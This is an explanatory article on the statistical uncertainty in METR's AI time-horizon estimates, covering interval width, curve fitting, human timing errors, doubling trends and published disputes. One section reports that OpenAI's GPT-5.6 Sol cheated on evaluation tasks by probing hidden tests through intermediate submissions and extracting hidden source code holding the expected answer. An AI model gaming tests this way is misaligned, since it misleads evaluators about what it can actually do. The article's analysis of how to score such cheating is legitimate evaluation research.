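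When METR moved to new evaluation software, it ran five models on the same tasks with both its old system, Vivaria, and the replacement, Inspect. The time horizon of o3 was 94 minutes (49 to 171) on Vivaria and 78 minutes (39 to 150) on Inspect. The intervals are nearly the same, but a paired test on the task scores found that o3 did significantly better on Vivaria. METR explains that the intervals overstate the variation between runs because they also cover uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both systems ran the same tasks.

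The growth trend is more certain than any single horizon, because an error that raises every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. For models released since 2023, METR gives a doubling time of 165 days (129 to 211) on the old suite and 131 days (107 to 161) on TH1.1. The doubling time is shorter on TH1.1 because older models' horizons fell and recent models' horizons rose, so the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the suite. A later reanalysis that allows for errors in the human times, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), changed doubling times by less than 10%.

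### The dispute over METR's chart

*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accuses METR of producing "egregious" confidence intervals and hiding them with a misleading chart. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. The chart was cut off at the top, so readers couldn't see how far the interval for Opus 4.6 extended. The post asks for many more tasks, particularly ones that take between 16 hours and five days.

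LawrenceC, who works at METR, replied that the intervals are large but mostly reflect uncertainty about the task suite, so that "the differences between models are generally significant". LawrenceC suggested that the real remedy was to present this uncertainty better. LawrenceC agreed completely that there is a shortage of long tasks, and said Opus 4.6's horizon was beyond what METR could accurately measure with TH1.1.

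The complaint about the chart is fair, because it cut off the most important part of the interval. The argument from overlap is much weaker, for the reasons above. LawrenceC's answer holds for models as far apart as o3 and Opus 4.5 but is less reliable for close competitors. Grok 4 and o3 were not significantly different, and Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are a borderline case.

One commenter observed that METR could have drawn intervals of one standard error, which would look narrower without making the measurement more precise.

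LawrenceC disputed the critics' view that money could easily solve the lack of long tasks. METR and Epoch AI had built a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, but it was less representative of the existing suite, and models had partly saturated it before it was finished. According to another reply in the thread, the work on the existing human times, which are still incomplete, amounts to several researcher-years. A deeper difficulty, according to Cotra, is that a month of software work can usually be split into shorter pieces. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, so real tasks of that length may be rare.

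An earlier post, *How to game the METR plot*, objects that progress in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. In its example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but none of the six lasting two to four hours. The model's estimated horizon was 59 minutes because its failures on the longer tasks lowered the whole curve.

The count of 14 tasks is correct, but the estimate rests on more evidence than that because the logistic curve is also fitted to shorter and longer tasks. With β at 0.6, the success rate near the horizon falls by about 15 percentage points each time task length doubles. Using the variance from the GPT-5 example, 14 tasks alone would give an interval that extends by a factor of about 2.8 in each direction. METR's interval for GPT-5 on the old suite extends by a factor of about 2.0, about what 30 tasks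 near the horizon would give. That is still a small sample for a figure that, according to the post, has probably influenced large investments.

The extra precision depends on the shape of the curve. A commenter who estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length got somewhat wider intervals but a similar overall trend. One of the original paper's authors disagreed with some of the post but ranked the limited number and range of tasks among the main reasons people misinterpret time horizons.

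The same post warns that the task descriptions are public, so developers could train on similar tasks, deliberately or not. If they did, the horizon would rise without an equal gain on other work. The interval wouldn't widen to account for this, because the bootstrap would resample the same unusually easy tasks.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with a new task suite, Time Horizon 2 (TH2). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that TH2 adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. The longer tasks address the main cause of the wide intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. But the lengths of these tasks are partly estimates, so a narrower bootstrap interval wouldn't necessarily mean a more accurate horizon.

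The update puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is within the interval of 107 to 161 days that TH1.1 gave for models since 2023, though near its lower end. The new estimate therefore doesn't by itself show that progress has accelerated.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present new results alongside robustness checks, diagnostics for the time horizon and a separate capability index, the MCI. An index can avoid some of the difficulty of timing people on very long tasks, but it usually has a drawback. Nguyen and Fithian explain that Epoch AI's index can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to human time, but its units are harder to interpret.

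A time horizon on automatically graded tasks cannot measure some of the open-ended work in the update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Even a very precise time horizon for software tasks with clear pass marks would not have predicted either result.

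## Uncertainty that METR's interval leaves out

METR's bootstrap resamples task families, tasks and runs, but it uses the same type of curve, the same human completion times and the same decisions about which runs count as successes every time. A mistake in any of these can shift an estimate and its interval without widening the interval.

On 20 March 2026, METR published Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which measures how much these assumptions change the estimates. Its main case is Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% time horizon of any model, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 is the model most sensitive to the assumptions because it is closest to the upper end of the task suite.

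### A penalty that flattened the curve

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software didn't look for the best-fitting curve. It maximised

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

where β is the slope of the curve and C was 10. The second term is a regularization penalty, which statisticians use to stop a fit from following noise. Here it pulled every slope towards zero, which Barry says was not well motivated. METR has since raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

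A slope (β) that is too shallow tends to make the estimated horizon too high for strong models and too low for weak ones. METR has plenty of short and medium tasks, which largely determine a strong model's success rate at those lengths. The slope then determines how much longer tasks must be before the success rate falls to 50%. If a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 9.9 hours with a β of 0.6 but 13.7 hours with a β of 0.5. For a weak model, the error runs the other way because most tasks are longer than its horizon.

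The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% change is small next to an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but the bootstrap could not have revealed the mistake because every redraw used the same penalty.

### Failures on easy tasks

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them, and each such failure has a large effect on the fit. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. This drop is 0.7 if p is 50% and 6.9 if p is 99.9%. A flatter curve makes the large drops smaller, so these failures flatten the whole curve. This raises a strong model's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon.

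Barry demonstrated this by editing the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. These figures imply that β rose from about 0.4 to about 0.65. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially.

Barry then tried eleven other ways to fit the success rates. One assumes a small chance of failure on every task, however easy, and another gives all models the same slope. Others, such as a rolling average over tasks of similar length, assume no particular shape. The estimated 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.

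These methods differ in how well they predict results. Barry left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the agents' results on the missing family. The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours. Nguyen and Fithian later compared the same two logistic methods on 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the shared slope did better on 11. Their result strengthens the case that 12 hours is too high.

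Nguyen and Fithian also dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. They related difficulty to human time with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data.

The spline is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The spline's estimates for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

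For the strongest models, the spline and the shared-slope curve are nearly the same. But METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen again beyond that. Anyone who extends the suite to longer tasks would have to check again whether the two curves agree.

### Four tasks with a large effect

METR has published the descriptions and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks, including all five in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by at most 5 to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

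Four RE-Bench tasks account for almost all of this drop. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs on them, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

One possible explanation for the drop is that Opus 4.6 had trained on the public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The public tasks involve optimising something, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks of that kind. Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can matter.

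If so, METR's interval already accounts for it, because many bootstrap redraws leave out some of the RE-Bench tasks, and 7 hours 11 minutes is well inside the interval. No bootstrap could correct for training on public tasks, though.

### How long the tasks take people

METR's time horizons also depend on how it measures human completion times. In a January 2026 note for METR, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper, lists several judgement calls. Using the arithmetic instead of the geometric mean of human times would increase the averages by about 25%. Top engineers would be faster than the contractors METR hired. METR also leaves out failed human attempts because, Kwa says, people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Treating an unsuccessful eight-hour attempt as evidence that a task takes longer than eight hours would make the tasks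 look longer.

The times also contain random error. Barry compared several people's times on the same task, and compared experts' estimates with measured times. About 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4. If the errors are independent, averaging three attempts reduces the factor of 3 to about 1.8. But most of the longest tasks have no measured times to average.

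Random errors in task length don't fully cancel out. At the accuracy Barry measured, experts would judge about one in ten eight-hour tasks to take more than 30 hours. If the suite contains more eight-hour tasks than 30-hour ones, many tasks labeled as 30 hours are really shorter, and a model that passes them gets credit for longer work than it did. The errors also mix easy and hard tasks at every labeled length, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length.

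The simpler of Barry's two methods for estimating the size of this effect treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowers recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Some horizons remain above eight hours, and Barry takes this as a sign that extreme overestimates of the longest tasks are not responsible for them. This is only mildly reassuring, because the changed data contain no task longer than eight hours, so any horizon above that depends entirely on the shape of the curve.

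The other method, simulate and extrapolate (SIMEX), adds more error to the data to find out what the existing error did:

1. Estimate how much random error the human times already contain.
2. Add further error of the same kind, in a known amount λ. At λ = 1, the total error variance is twice the original.
3. Create 200 such data sets for each value of λ and fit a time horizon to each one.
4. Fit the relationship between added error and horizon, and extend it back to λ = −1, where the error would be zero.

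Barry assumes that the horizon changes by a factor of e^(cλ), where c is a constant to estimate. The corrected horizon is the observed one multiplied by e^(−c). For Opus 4.6, this gives 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% less than the standard estimate. From several versions of the analysis, Barry concludes that the correction could lower the model's horizon by 25 to 40%.

SIMEX is limited because it measures only the effect of adding error and must extrapolate to the effect of removing it. Doubling the error variance raised the horizon of Opus 4.6 by about 57% on average, but the results ranged from no change to an increase of 150%. Barry can't rule out any true reduction between 0 and 60%. With a 60% reduction, the horizon would be 4.8 hours, slightly below the lower end of METR's interval. SIMEX also can't correct an error that all the human times share, such as the bias that would result if contractors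 worked more slowly than typical professionals.

An independent analysis by ErnestScribbler, published on LessWrong on 29 November 2026, included the uncertainty in human completion times in the horizon estimates, which widened their intervals by 14%. On a logarithmic scale, this would turn an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours into about 4.7 to 84 hours. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people had a much larger effect, shifting horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%.

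If that last adjustment applies equally to Opus 4.6, it cancels much of the SIMEX correction. Multiplying the two gives a horizon of about 10 to 11 hours. Barry's estimates alone may therefore overstate how inflated the standard figure is.

### How METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating

The largest disagreement came from deciding what counts as success. In June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one case, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

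METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about the horizon.

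A few long tasks can have such a large effect because the curve is so flat. Suppose an agent honestly passes half of its runs on 12-hour tasks and cheats on another 30%. The horizon is near 12 hours if the cheating counts as failure. Counting it as success raises the pass rate to 80% and, with a slope of about 0.4 like Opus 4.6's, raises the horizon to roughly 130 hours.

METR's standard rule makes sense for measuring how much work the agent completes without cheating. It is less suitable for measuring the model's capability, because an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the runs with cheating is justified only if cheating had nothing to do with how hard the agent found the task, which seems unlikely. If the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, the 71-hour figure is too high.

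METR presents all three results in its summary and considers none of them a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, but METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

METR was right to publish the alternatives. Quoting only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would make this estimate look more precise than the one for Opus 4.6, whose interval is wider in relative terms. For every model, the estimate also depends on how much cheating METR catches. According to its time horizon page, automated searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then check them.

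### Whether 80% horizons are ten times too long

In February 2026, Jonas Moss argued in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. METR had reported about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Moss estimated 0.8 minutes.

The argument depends on whether "80% success" refers to a randomly chosen task or to one of average difficulty. The two can differ when some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. Suppose half of all 30-minute tasks are easy, with a 98% success rate, and half are hard, with a 62% rate. A randomly chosen task then has an 80% chance of success, but a task of average difficulty, halfway between the two on the logistic curve's log-odds scale, has a chance of about 90%. The 80% horizon is therefore longer for tasks of average difficulty than for randomly chosen tasks. Moss argued that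 METR reported the longer horizon, although users need the shorter one.

METR staff replied that the method doesn't calculate average difficulty. It fits one curve to all the runs, including those on unusually hard tasks, so the curve is closer to the success rate on a random task than on one of average difficulty. Moss accepted that METR wasn't estimating success on tasks of average difficulty, but doubted that its method fully captures success on random ones.

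The reply is convincing on the main point, because a curve fitted to all tasks of a given length already includes the hard ones, though its shape may still be wrong. A statistician who works with METR offered a likely reason for Moss's very short horizons. Moss's analysis treats experts' rough time estimates as if they were measured, so errors in those estimates make tasks of the same length seem to differ more in difficulty than they do.

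The statistician's model, which uses Moss's definition of success on a random task, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. Barry's alternative curves and error corrections also mostly raised the 80% horizons. The claim of a tenfold overstatement therefore has little support, but the 80% horizon is still a weak measurement. As Kwa explains, METR fits only two numbers per AI model, so an agent that improves on hard tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon.

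### METR's claim that other choices stay inside the interval

Barry concludes that reasonable alternatives generally give estimates inside METR's intervals, and that the choice of tasks is still the largest source of error. The table lists the estimates for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon (hours) |
|---|---|
| METR's standard analysis | 12.0 |
| Task lengths capped at eight hours | About 10 to 11 |
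| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 |
| Same slope for all models | 8.4 |
| SIMEX correction | 7.6 |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 |
| Private tasks only, with SIMEX | 5.2 to 5.6 |

Each change on its own leaves the estimate between 5.3 and 66 hours. The last row combines two changes, and two of its four curves give estimates just below 5.3 hours. These results don't disprove Barry's claim, because leaving out the public tasks is partly a change in task selection, which the interval is meant to cover.

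However, staying inside the interval is a weak test, because the interval covers only random variation from the selection of tasks and runs. If the analysis also makes the estimate too high, the whole interval should move down. For example, reducing the estimate by 30% and keeping the same relative width would give about 8.4 hours, with an interval of 3.7 to 46 hours.

Task selection is clearly a larger source of error than the choice of curve. For Opus 4.6, the lower bound of the interval is the estimate divided by 2.3 and the upper bound is 5.5 times the estimate, while estimates from different curves differ by a factor of about 1.5. Error in the human times is closer in size to error from task selection, because a systematic error in those times could move the horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of cheating mattered far more than anything in the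 standard interval, but METR had not yet evaluated that model when Barry wrote the note.

All of these horizons are for tasks like METR's. Kwa reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research.

### Differences between models

Kwa thinks comparisons between models are only a bit less uncertain than estimates of a single model's horizon, even though models share many sources of error. Kwa therefore sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

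Errors cancel out in a comparison only if they change both horizons by the same factor. Slow contractors would probably have that effect, but several of the problems above affect Opus 4.6 much more than other models. Its standard horizon is about 2.4 times that of Opus 4.5, which is roughly five hours. If removing the public tasks changed Opus 4.5's horizon by at most 10%, the ratio would fall to between 1.3 and 1.6.

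The way cheating is scored can change which model has the longer time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about the same as Opus 4.6's 12 hours, but more than 20 times as long as Opus 4.6's if cheating counts as success. A claim that one of them has the longer horizon therefore needs to state the scoring rule.

### The growth trend

The growth rate is much less sensitive to these problems. The horizon doubled about 7.5 times between GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours). Lowering Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, the correction estimated with SIMEX, would remove only about 0.65 of a doubling and make the average doubling time about 9% longer. ErnestScribbler likewise found changes of under 10%. Moss's model gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), almost exactly METR's 131 days for models released since 2023.

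The choice of tasks had a larger effect than any of these reanalyses. When METR (2026) moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, while its estimate since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. METR used the new task suite to re-estimate the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models.

Recent acceleration is harder to establish because the evidence for it depends on the longest tasks, most of which have no measured human times. Kwa credits this point to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. The horizon doubled only about 2.6 times between o3, at two hours, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. If experts had overestimated how long the longest tasks take humans by enough to double Opus 4.6's horizon, only about 1.6 of those doublings would be real, and the doubling time over that period would be about 60% longer.

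ErnestScribbler raises another possibility, that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and real growth would be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

Forecasts are even less certain, because they depend on the shape of future growth as well as the current rate. Moss found that four growth curves fit the existing data about equally well. With a constant doubling time, models would reach a one-month 50% horizon around September 2028 (interval March 2028 to May 2029). With one form of accelerating growth, the date would be around November 2027 (interval March 2027 to October 2028). Both intervals are too narrow, because Moss treated the human times as exact.
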